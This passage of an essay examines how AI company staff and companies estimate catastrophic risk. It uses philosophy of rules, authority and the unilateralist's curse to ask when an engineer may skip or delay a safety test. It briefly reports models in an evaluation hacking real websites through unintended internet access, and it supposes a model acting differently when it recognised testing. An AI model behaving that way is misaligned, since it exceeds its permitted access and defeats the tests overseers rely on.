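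Hubinger knew how the company reached its findings. In 2025 he and a colleague, Daniel Ziegler, wrote the internal review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an early report on misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in the report that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

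Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and could do so "in the next few years", as quoted by the writer Cal Newport, who criticised the statements. Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

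These statements show that some well-placed employees were very worried, but not how common such views were, because people who shared Coxon's fears had the most reason to respond to his post. Marks also claimed that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but this is one manager's impression and would need a proper survey to confirm.

The percentages are also uncertain. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10% chance when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The wording of the questions probably influenced the answers, much as METR feared it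 had at Anthropic.

### How a low finding and a high estimate can both be right

Anthropic's August rating covered models the company had built by mid-July, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years and included systems from any company, even those not yet designed. He could therefore accept the "low" rating and still expect a serious chance of disaster.

Small risks add up over many releases. Suppose, for illustration, that a company releases 20 models over a decade and each release carries an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all 20 safely is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%.

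The total risk depends heavily on the assumptions. If the first ten releases each carried a risk of 0.1% and the next ten a risk of 1%, the total would be about 10.5%, nearly all of it from the later models. This is closer to Hubinger's view, since he was more worried about future systems than present ones. But a company's models often share training methods and may share flaws. If the only risk were a hidden flaw common to every model, with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster at the first release and no chance after that, the total would remain 0.5% however many models followed.

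The calculation doesn't show whether Hubinger's estimate is correct, and Anthropic has not given "low" a numerical value to compare it with. But it does show a weakness in judging risk one period at a time, because a company could follow its framework perfectly, find a low risk every time, and still expose the world to a large total risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of its current models together, but they don't add the risk from those models to the risk from later ones.

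Anthropic has no official long-term probability for Hubinger to contradict. In February, it wrote that it had no internal consensus on how likely automated research was to cause major, lasting changes in the global balance of power. It considered such changes at least plausible once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance key fields.

### Five reasons why estimates differ

An employee and a company can judge risk differently because they consider different time spans or kinds of risk, or because they disagree about the facts, how much risk to tolerate or how much weight to give to benefits. Differences in time span are the easiest to resolve. If an employee says the risk is 10% and the company says it is low, both should first state which systems and years they mean. They may agree about the current models. Any disagreement about later ones is a disagreement about forecasts,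 and the evidence needed to settle it may not be available until those models exist.

An employee may also be estimating absolute risk while the company estimates marginal risk. Anthropic assessed both in its February report, but it assessed absolute risk for a hypothetical industry in which every developer had models and practices like its own. Hubinger's estimate presumably covers the real industry, which includes less careful developers. Clear definitions would remove much of this confusion. Evidence about competitors could help with the rest, because marginal risk depends on what they would do if the company held back. If they regularly matched each new model within weeks, that would suggest one company's restraint makes little difference, although nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

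More evidence helps most when people disagree about facts, such as what a model can do, whether a safeguard works or how companies will act. METR learned more about Opus 4.6 from months of public use than from the opinions of 16 employees. Incidents can also change minds. Zvi doubted Anthropic's confidence that it would notice dangerous behaviour, because the company had taken some time to notice that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access and had hacked real websites in three cases.

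Some of these disagreements arise because employees know facts that outsiders don't. For its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic let technical staff read passages removed from the public version. An engineer who had seen a safeguard fail might reasonably give a higher estimate of the risk than an outside expert. But employees see only part of the company's work, and the engineer may not know that another team has already fixed the problem.

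Other factual disagreements are about how people will behave, even though they seem to be about technology. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two employees could share that view and put the chance of disaster in those circumstances at 80%. If one thought there was a 10% chance that companies would build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and the other thought there was a 50% chance, their estimates of the risk of disaster by this route would be 8% and 40%. Evidence about companies' willingness to slow down would do more to narrow that gap than another test of a model.

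People can agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about what to do, because they tolerate different amounts of risk. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of doom may be expressing enormous uncertainty, as Axios notes, but almost nobody would accept those odds from an aeroplane or a drug. Whether a writer calls a risk "low" also depends partly on the writer's tolerance. Zvi considered much the same evidence as Anthropic in August and leaned towards "medium", observing that the company had no strict definition of either word. No test of a model can establish how much danger is acceptable. Governments have to set that limit for aircraft and drugs, and they could do the same for AI.

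People who agree about everything else can reach different conclusions because they weigh benefits differently. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because its position at the frontier let it pursue useful applications of AI, show that safety measures were practical and inform the public about the technology. Coxon knew the argument that Anthropic would be more responsible than its rivals, but thought this reasoning was driving the company into a race. Evidence could settle part of this dispute, such as whether competitors copy Anthropic's safety measures, but not how many cured diseases would justify a given chance of extinction. An employee who learned that no competitor had copied those measures would have good reason to turn against Anthropic's strategy, even if her estimate of the danger had not changed.

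## Why following a rule can be right when breaking it looks better

When an employee believes that following a safety framework in a particular case will do harm, breaking it can seem the obvious choice, because the framework exists to prevent harm. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to follow a rule in such cases, mostly using examples from law, promises and games. Some think a person can have good reason to follow a rule even when breaking it would do more good, while others call this superstition.

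### Practices and the acts within them

The American philosopher John Rawls thought people often confuse justifying an act with justifying the practice it belongs to. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), he imagined a boy who asks his father why a certain man went to jail. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty, which justifies jailing him by pointing to a rule. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting the public, which justifies the whole practice by pointing to its effects. Judges have to give the first kind of answer, while legislators can give the second.

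Rawls used this distinction to defend utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. The philosopher E. F. Carritt had objected that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if it would deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replied by asking who would have the power to do this, and imagined an institution called "telishment", which lets senior judges and officials frame an innocent person during a crime wave whenever they think it best for society. It would be very hard to keep them in check, and people would wonder whether each convict was guilty and whether they might be framed next. A utilitarian would almost certainly reject telishment, even if a particular hanging seemed worthwhile.

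An engineer who wants to skip a safety test just this once can ask herself whether she would support a rule that let every engineer skip a test whenever they thought it best. If not, she needs a reason why she should have a power she would deny her colleagues.

Rawls treated promises in the same way. People make promises so that others can plan around them, and this only works if the person who promises gives up the freedom to do whatever later seems best. As Rawls put it, "weighing the case on its merits is not open to him". He allowed some excuses, including that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. But he thought that someone whose only excuse is that breaking the promise was best on the whole has not understood what a promise is.

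This argument works best for rules that create the activity they govern. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood baseball. Other rules summarise experience. A doctor might find that telling dying patients the truth usually does more harm than good, and make a rule of not telling them. She can set that rule aside for an unusual patient without misunderstanding it.

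A safety framework contains rules of both kinds. People can officially approve a release only under the rules that say who approves it. But an engineer can put an untested model on sale just as easily as a tested one, and the model will do the same good or harm whatever the framework requires. Rawls's argument shows that she can't defend herself, as an engineer working under the framework, by saying that skipping the test was best, but it doesn't show that skipping it did more harm than good.

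### Rules that are usually right

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that views like this one gave rules too much authority. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he imagined a rule that gives the best result in 99% of cases. Such a rule is a sensible guide for anyone who is in a hurry or might be biased. But someone who has worked out the consequences impartially may know that a case belongs to the other 1%. Smart thought that obeying the rule then, when breaking it would prevent misery, would be "superstitious rule-worship".

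He compared this person to a navigator whose printed tables give the ship's correct position 99% of the time. A long calculation from the original astronomical data would always give the correct position. Most sailors have no time for the calculation, so it is reasonable for them to use the tables. But a navigator who had done the calculation, and was sure of it, would be foolish to steer by the tables when the two disagreed.

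This conclusion is hard to fault because Smart assumes that the navigator knows the right answer. He accepted that the tables might be the better guide if the navigator was likely enough to miscalculate. He also thought that people calculate badly when their own interests are involved. A man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to trust ordinary morality. Employees of AI companies have similar biases. An engineer who has spent a year on a model and owns shares in the company will want to believe that the model is safe, while a colleague who has been reading about extinction may be too quick to see danger.

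Smart's concession allows the best reply to him, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). Schauer compared ways of making decisions over many cases instead of one. If judges who follow a rule make six mistakes in a thousand cases, and judges who use their own judgement make ten, the rule is better, even though it will sometimes force a judge to do something that looks plainly wrong. Schauer thought that people who reject a rule because of one bad result make a statistical error, like someone who throws a double six and concludes that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

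Even philosophers who judge whether each act is right by its consequences seldom recommend calculating those consequences every time. Brad Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four reasons. People often don't know what the consequences will be, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially when they are biased or rushed. They may also lose each other's trust, because nobody can rely on a person who will lie or break a promise whenever doing so seems to have better consequences. Philosophers disagree about how serious this last problem would be, but it could affect safety testing. A regulator would learn little from a company's clean test results if she knew that its staff ran the tests only when they expected trouble.

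### Exceptions for disasters

Hooker defends rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. A person should therefore normally keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. But a code with no exceptions would be terrible in an emergency, so Hooker includes a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the others. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break the promise to save a drowning child, but not to do a stranger a small favour that would bring slightly more benefit than the lunch.

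Nobody can say exactly how much harm makes a disaster. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, accepts that some cases will have no definite answer, but she thinks allowing for such cases counts in favour of Hooker's theory.

Employees of AI companies face a different difficulty with the clause, which is that they disagree about how likely a given release is to cause a disaster, even though nearly all would agree that an attack with a new pathogen would be one. If the clause let people break a rule whenever they feared a disaster, the most anxious employees could ignore much of the framework, and so could anyone who feared what a rival would do with a lead. But nobody could use the clause if it required certainty. A usable clause has to depend on how likely the disaster is and what would be lost by breaking the rule if the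 fear was mistaken.

A more basic objection to rule consequentialism is that if rules matter only because of their good consequences, it seems incoherent to follow one when breaking it would have better consequences. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* explains that the problem arises as soon as the rules require any act that doesn't itself do the most good. Hooker replies that his theory doesn't have to start from a duty to do the most good, because people can accept it on the grounds that it fits their considered moral judgements better than its rivals do. In *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, Hooker (2026) considers this appeal to fit, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as one of several arguments for the theory.

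His reply will satisfy people who already think that promises and prohibitions matter for their own sake. It will be less satisfying to an engineer who supports her company's framework only because it prevents harm, because she still needs a reason to follow it when she expects that doing so will cause harm.

### The gap

Rules go wrong because they are general. Schauer gives the example of a minimum driving age of 16, which is meant to allow only responsible drivers on the road but excludes some careful 15-year-olds and allows some reckless adults. Similarly, a safety framework can require a month of tests for a harmless model and none for a danger that its writers didn't foresee.

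A rule that people ignored whenever it didn't serve its purpose would only be a rule of thumb. Schauer thinks a true rule gives people a reason to follow it even in those cases. He argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that this makes rules a way of deciding who has power. In one of his examples, a police officer may not bug a suspect without a court order, except in certain emergencies. She might correctly believe that bugging this suspect would stop a dangerous criminal and do no harm. Schauer would still be reluctant to let her do it, because she would be rewriting the rule instead of applying it. An engineer who invents an exemption from her company's safety framework is also rewriting the rule, but one who uses an exemption already in the framework is applying it.

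Schauer's conclusion seems to put the officer in an impossible position. She should presumably do what she believes is best after considering everything, including the value of having a rule. But whoever designs the system should stop her if officers in general would make more mistakes by using their own judgement. Schauer called this the asymmetry of authority. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, called it the gap, and *The Gap* (Alexander, 1991) describes it as a possible difference between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require.

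In 1857, the Supreme Court excluded Black people from citizenship in *Dred Scott*. Abraham Lincoln refused to treat the court's reasoning as binding. Alexander and Schauer believed that officials should normally accept the court's reading of the constitution, even when it is mistaken, because a society needs some way to settle its disputes. But Alexander (2026) recalls in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* that they saw no contradiction in thinking that the court was right to demand Lincoln's obedience and that Lincoln was right to refuse.

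An organisation might try to close the gap by adding an exception to the rule, such as "run the test unless the reasons for skipping it are stronger". Alexander thinks this would make the rule almost worthless. Everyone would have to weigh the reasons themselves, and the rule exists because people often do that badly.

Schauer suggests giving rules extra weight, so that people break them only for very strong reasons. He thinks American judges already treat many legal rules this way, taking a quick look at the wider circumstances and applying the rule unless something serious stands out. Alexander replies that this still leaves a gap between what a person must do and what she has good reason to do. Suppose she may break a rule only if the reasons for breaking it outweigh the reasons for following it by more than 10 points, and in one case they outweigh them by 6. The 6 points already allow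 for any damage to the rule, so she has good reason to break it, but the extra weight requires her to obey. Schauer's proposal would still be useful, because it would prevent many mistaken decisions to break rules.

Alexander thinks the gap may make it right to punish people who break a good rule with good reason, because letting them off would encourage others who wrongly think they have a good reason. On this reasoning, an AI company could dismiss an engineer for skipping a required test, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schauer expected people to find such punishments hard to impose. He suggested leaving departures unpunished when they turn out well and punishing them very severely when they turn out badly, so that people would break a rule only when they were very sure they were right. Alexander objected that too many people would still break rules wrongly, and that it is harsh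 to punish an honest mistake so severely.

Alexander and Sherwin (2001), in *The Rule of Rules*, treat this conflict as a central problem for all law. They argue in *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* that rule-makers in a sense lie to the people they govern, because anyone who issues a serious rule implies that following it is right in every case it covers. This is false, but rule-makers have reason to hope people believe it. A company that trains its staff to think the framework is always right may get fewer mistaken departures from it, but its staff may also stop looking for the framework's flaws.

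Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, considers what she thinks is the most promising way round the problem. The philosopher Michael Bratman points out that people have limited time to think, so they do better if they make plans and don't reconsider them at every step. On his view, it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, as long as this habit serves the person well over time. An engineer who decided on her first day to run every required test could then rationally run today's test without asking whether it is worthwhile.

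Sherwin thinks this defence fails when the engineer already has evidence that the rule is wrong in this case. She compares this engineer to a shipowner described by the nineteenth-century philosopher W. K. Clifford. The shipowner doubted that his ship was seaworthy but talked himself out of his doubts and sent it to sea with passengers aboard, and it sank. An engineer who sticks to her plan by refusing to think about what she knows makes a similar mistake.

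However, the engineer's evidence should include what she knows about her own reliability. If engineers who feel as sure as she does are usually wrong, she can weigh all her evidence honestly and still conclude that she should run the test. The gap then matters only when she has good reason to think she is right even after allowing for her mistakes. Alexander doubts that anyone can close the gap completely, although Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, gives some reasons to think it might be possible.

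### A test for when to depart

A simple formula can help someone decide whether to break a rule. She should depart from it only if

pG > (1 − p)L + C

Here p is the probability that this case is a true exception, where breaking the rule would do more good than following it. G is the gain from breaking the rule in a true exception, and L is the loss from breaking it otherwise. C is the damage that breaking the rule does to its reliability. For example, colleagues may start to make their own exceptions, or outsiders may stop trusting the rule. C applies in full whether or not breaking the rule was justified.

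Suppose that a judge hears 1,000 cases and that the usual rule gives the wrong result in 20 of them. She correctly identifies 90% of these exceptions and 90% of the ordinary cases. She therefore spots 18 of the 20 exceptions, but also wrongly sees an exception in 98 of the 980 ordinary cases. In total, she departs from the rule 116 times and is right only 18 times, or about 16% of the time. Most of her departures are mistakes because there are 49 times as many ordinary cases as exceptions.

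If each correct departure gains 10 points, each mistaken one loses 5 and C is zero, the judge gains 180 points and loses 490. This leaves her 310 points worse off than if she had followed the rule every time, even though a correct departure gains twice as much as a mistaken one loses. The result depends heavily on her false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary cases she mistakes for exceptions.

| False-alarm rate | Correct departures | Mistaken departures | Share correct | Points compared with always obeying |
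|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% | −310 |
| 3.7% | 18 | about 36 | 33% | about 0 |
| 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% | about +131 |

The judge breaks even when a third of her departures are correct. The formula gives the same result when rearranged as p > (L + C) ÷ (G + L), which is 5 ÷ 15 here. If each departure also did 1 point of damage to the rule, she would need to be right 40% of the time to break even.

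The judge might feel 90% sure each time she departs from the rule, but the chance that she is right is only 16%. To estimate that chance, she would have to know how often people with similar evidence turn out to be right. Few employees have such a record, but they should at least ask how common true exceptions are, because if exceptions are rare, even a careful person will wrongly identify many.

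This criterion doesn't always favour obedience. Suppose an engineer discovers that the software for a required test is broken and gives every model the same score. Almost nobody with evidence that good would be mistaken about whether the test was useful, so p would be close to 1. She would be in much the same position as Smart's navigator. Someone who feels a test is a waste of time but has no particular evidence is much more like the judge with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

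Smart did a similar calculation for four drivers who are about to meet at a crossroads in a country with no traffic rules. All of them are in the habit of stopping, but one considers driving on to catch a train. Smart thought driving on would be rational only if the benefit of catching the train was greater than three times one driver's loss in a crash, multiplied by the chance that any given driver fails to stop. This seems to leave out the loss to the driver who goes on, which would roughly double the expected loss. Either way, a crash is so much worse than a missed train that each driver should probably stop, even if the others are very likely to do the same.

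### An engineer who wants to skip a test

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has written a small update to a model that is already on sale. The update fixes a flaw in the filters that some users have exploited to get help with cyberattacks. The company's framework requires a three-day test of every updated model, in case it has gained a dangerous ability. The engineer is sure her update is harmless and wants to release it immediately.

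In this case, p is the probability that the test would find nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing the hole three days early would gain 10 points, and that releasing a model with a dangerous ability would lose 500. Skipping the test would also lose 5 points, because other engineers would become more likely to skip theirs. She should then skip the test only if p is greater than 505 ÷ 510, or about 99.02%. Even if 99 of every 100 updates like hers passed the test, she should run it, because the expected gain from skipping it would be 9.9 points and the expected loss would be 10.

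She probably has better options than simply obeying or breaking the rule. The company might be able to switch off the affected feature for three days, or someone with the authority might grant an exemption. If switching off the feature would prevent most of the attacks, skipping the test might gain only 2 points more than that. This is less than the 5 points of damage to the rule, so she shouldn't skip the test even if she is certain the model is safe.

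The result is very different when the departure is cautious. Suppose another model has passed all its tests and the framework allows its release, but the engineer has found signs that it behaved differently when it recognised it was being tested. She considers delaying the release for three days without permission so that her colleagues can investigate. Now p is the probability that the model is dangerous in a way the tests missed. The delay prevents a loss of 500 points if the model is dangerous and costs 10 points if it is not. With the same 5 points of damage to the rule, the delay is worthwhile if p is greater than 15 ÷ 510, or about 3%.

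If she made such decisions as accurately as the judge with a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about one in six of her delays would be justified. But over 1,000 releases, her 18 correct delays would gain 9,000 points, her 98 mistaken ones would lose 980, and damage to the rule would subtract another 580, leaving a gain of 7,440. Judgement that is too poor to justify skipping tests may therefore be good enough to justify a short delay.

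These results depend on what happens after the delay. If nobody investigates and the company releases the same model three days later, the engineer has gained almost nothing. The loss could also be much greater than 10 points if a careless rival used the time to take the lead. If the loss were 250 points, she would need to be about 34% sure that the model was dangerous. The 5 points of damage may also be too low, because a company would probably start to ignore an engineer who held up 98 safe releases.

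### What the test leaves out

Secrecy makes it worse for the engineer to skip the test, because nobody who relied on the test would know to look for a problem. But the calculation can make breaking a rule in secret seem better. If nobody ever found out that she had skipped the test, her colleagues wouldn't copy her and C would be close to zero. With a 99% chance that the model was safe, the calculation would then favour skipping the test.

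Rawls discusses a similar puzzle about promises, from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A son promises his dying father to deal with the estate in a certain way, and nobody else knows. Breaking the promise can't weaken anyone's faith in promises, yet most people think the promise binds him as much as any other. Smart disagreed. In his version, a man stranded on a desert island promises a dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Smart thought the man should give it to a hospital instead if that would do more good, although he admitted that in practice he would probably keep the promise.

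If Ross is right, an engineer who has promised to follow the framework has a reason to run the test that the formula leaves out. But Rawls would excuse her from the promise if keeping it would have extremely severe consequences. Alexander doubts that a promise can ever create a duty to do something wrong. He points out that nobody can make a murder right by promising enough people to commit it, and he thinks the same is true of stealing a dime. Her promise is therefore a good reason to run a tedious test, but it can't oblige her to help release a model when she has strong evidence that it will kill people.

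The test also leaves out fairness. Smart considered a man who secretly waters his flowers during a drought, despite an official ban. He uses too little water to do any harm, and he gives the flowers to a home for old ladies. Smart thought both sides had some merit, but many people would think it unfair of the man to take water that his neighbours are giving up. A team that skips its tests while other teams accept the delay treats those teams much as the man treats his neighbours, even if its model is safe.

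Finally, G and L add together gains and losses that fall on different people. When the engineer skips the test, her company and its customers get the update sooner, but the people who might die in an attack include strangers who never agreed to the risk. Carritt's innocent man raises the same problem, because the benefit to everyone else doesn't seem to justify hanging him. Rawls mentions one solution: seek the greatest benefit for society without violating anyone's rights. On that view, the engineer could be wrong to skip the test even if the calculation favoured skipping it, because she has no right to risk strangers' lives. The strangers would have a weaker complaint about a three-day delay, since most would lose only three days' use of a better model.

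## When to defer to the institution, and the danger of acting alone

An employee who believes her company's framework is wrong in a particular case has to consider that the company may be the better judge. It may have test results she hasn't seen and experts in subjects she never studied. Legal philosophers have long asked when a person should let someone else's decision replace her own, and Joseph Raz gave one of the most influential answers.

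### Raz's account of authority

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz imagined a woman called Ann, whose friend offers her an investment that she must accept or refuse the same evening. She could study the papers, but she is too tired to trust her judgement, so she refuses. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own opinion of the investment, though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good. Raz called this kind of reason an exclusionary reason.

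A job can also exclude some reasons for making a decision. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* gives the example of a sports commissioner whose favourite team is the Brewers. She may make a decision that helps the Brewers, but not because they are her favourite team.

Raz thought that orders from a legitimate authority exclude reasons in a similar way. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he discussed two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base her decision on the reasons that already apply to them. Once she has decided, they shouldn't add her decision to their own reasons and weigh them all again, because that would reopen the dispute. Her decision replaces the reasons she was asked to consider. Raz called this the pre-emption thesis. Likewise, if a safety officer has weighed the drawbacks of a delay and ordered one, an engineer shouldn't count those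 drawbacks again as a reason to release the model.

An arbitrator's decision binds the parties only if she has legitimate authority. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following her directives than by relying on their own judgement. Raz added an independence condition, which requires that acting correctly in the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. A wise matchmaker therefore has no authority to order people to marry, even if she would choose better than they would.

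### What an employee should ask

Raz's conditions suggest three questions for an employee. Does the company know more than she does about this decision? Is it free of interests that could bias its judgement? Is the matter within its remit?

The company usually knows more about a model as a whole, but an engineer who built one of the filters may know more about that filter. If she finds a flaw in it, she has good reason to doubt a decision that relied on it, and she can tell the people who made the decision. If they understand the flaw and still disagree with her, her case for overruling them is weaker because she no longer knows something they don't.

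A company that earns money from releasing a model has a reason to read the evidence favourably. Its finding that a model is safe is therefore less trustworthy than a finding that the model is dangerous, which would go against its interests. But even a biased company may make fewer mistakes than an employee relying on her own judgement. If so, she does better to follow the company, provided its mistakes aren't much more harmful than hers.

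A company has the authority to decide which models to release and who tests them, but not whether an employee should help break the law, which legislation she should support or whether she should keep working there. A researcher could accept that authority over every release and still campaign for a law to slow the whole industry down.

### Objections to Raz

Many critics think Raz makes authority too easy to acquire. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, objects that knowing more than someone doesn't give a person the right to command them. The philosopher Stephen Darwall offered the counterexample of a man who might save more sensibly if he treated a pension expert's advice as orders, but who wouldn't wrong the expert by ignoring it. McBride (2011) examines this counterexample and Raz's reply in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. In *Authority,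 Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason, because it shows that obeying would be wise, not that anyone is entitled to demand it.

*The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) argues, against Himma, that Raz does limit what an authority may decide, though reluctantly and not always clearly. The objection is also less serious for employees, because they have agreed to take direction at work. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or community membership could supply the special bond that some critics find missing from his account. An employment contract can explain why a company may give orders, but it doesn't make the company's estimate of a risk more accurate.

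People may also be unable to tell whether an authority meets Raz's conditions. Placani argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that this undermines Raz's requirement that people be able to know an authority is legitimate. An employee who knows less about biology than her company's experts can't easily check their reasoning, but she can look at their record, including what outsiders found when they examined earlier decisions. That record may be mixed. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was inadequate but agreed with the company's conclusion.

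The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff objected to all authority because he thought people have a duty to make their own moral decisions. One reply, based on Raz's account, is that a person can use her own judgement to decide whose judgement to trust. In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) examines how far this answers Wolff. The reply works well for an engineer who defers to a toxicologist about a toxin, but less well for someone who stops asking whether her work is harmful because her manager has approved it.

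Raz's conditions also leave room for legitimate authorities to make terrible decisions. According to *Lack of Authority*, Raz is disinclined to accept that a clearly wrong order binds no one. He did distinguish clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up 30 whole numbers and gets a total that includes a fraction, the total may be only slightly wrong, but anyone can see the mistake without redoing the sum. Another total might be wrong by thousands and still look normal.

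An engineer who notices that a safety report describes the wrong version of a model doesn't need to be a better judge of risk than the people who signed it. If her objection is only that they gave too much weight to a reassuring test, she does need to be a better judge, because she is repeating their work and reaching a different answer.

Some philosophers reject exclusionary reasons entirely. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, recalls debating them with Raz three times in the 1980s. A sceptic can treat an order as a strong but ordinary reason, which an employee should weigh against her other reasons. On that view, a big enough danger could always justify disobedience, but the employee would still have to estimate the danger correctly.

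### The unilateralist's curse

Even if an employee concludes that her company is biased, knows less than she does and has no right to decide the matter, she still has to consider how many other people could do what she is thinking of doing. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, where they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have brought in rabbits, but one person who thought it was harmless was enough to cause the damage.

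Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this kind of mistake is likely even when everyone involved is well-meaning and unbiased. In their model, N people can each take an action with a true value of V. If V is negative, nobody should take it. Each person estimates the value with some random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The probability that a given person wrongly thinks the action is good is

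p = 1 − F(−V)

and, if the errors are independent, the probability that at least one person takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose 20 employees know a technical detail that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publishing it would be good. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 88%.

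The group does badly because its most mistaken member decides. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. If the 20 employees averaged their estimates instead, many of their errors would cancel out.

The calculation assumes that each person makes mistakes independently, but colleagues read the same reports and talk to each other. In the table below, each employee still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the correlation between their errors varies.

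| How the errors are related | Chance that at least one person acts wrongly | Chance that a majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 people err independently | 88% | Less than one in a million |
| Four teams of five, with one shared judgement per team | 34% | 0.4% |
| Half the time all 20 share one judgement, otherwise they err independently | 49% | 5% |
| All 20 always share one judgement | 10% | 10% |

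When colleagues tend to make the same errors, it is less likely that at least one of them will act wrongly, but their agreement is also less reassuring. If 20 people all trust the same faulty test, a vote is no better than asking one of them. An employee who finds that everyone disagrees with her should therefore ask whether they have separate evidence or have all read the same summary.

### Ways to lift the curse

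Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias towards acting. The simplest way to reduce this bias is to share evidence and discuss it. This may resolve the disagreement, but it can take too long, and sometimes the disagreement is about whether to share the information at all.

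People can also correct for the curse privately. Before acting, an employee can ask whether the action would still look good if everyone else who could take it had decided against it. In one version of the model, harmful and beneficial actions are equally common and a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1 unit. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever she sees any benefit. If two people can act, each should do so only if the benefit looks greater than 0.54 units, and if four can, only if it looks greater than 1. Few employees could do this calculation for a real decision, because they would have to know how many people could act and how independent their judgements were.

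The remaining approach is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide, which the philosophers summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". People might follow an existing law or procedure, hold a vote or imagine how a vote would go. Similarly, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed it under guidelines from the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

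A group that votes has to decide who should take part. If only people able to act can vote, the group may exclude those who thought the project was a bad idea and never acquired the ability. At an AI company, the people excluded could include researchers who refused to work there. This rule would also exclude most of the people a disaster would harm.

Daniel Ellsberg's case is awkward for the principle. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that members of the public might also deserve a vote, and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version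 of the paper, that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concessions about history to argue against them.

Their best reply is that the curse can be useful when something else already makes people too obedient. Employees who publicly criticise their company may lose their jobs, so many will stay silent when they should speak. A strong principle of conformity could make this worse. An engineer who quietly skips a tedious test faces much less pressure to hold back, and may save herself some work. The principle is therefore more useful against private shortcuts than against public warnings, although a warning that reveals dangerous information can still be a serious mistake.

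### When everyone waits for someone else

Groups can also fail because nobody acts. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment in which students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

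A large group can still be likely to act, because only one person needs to get help. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one did would be 84%, almost the same as for a single person who thought she was alone. But employees may also conclude that there is no problem because nobody else looks worried. If 20 people noticed a flaw and each independently had only a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 33%. If their silence had a shared cause, such as a manager's known dislike of bad news, the chance could be as low as 2%.

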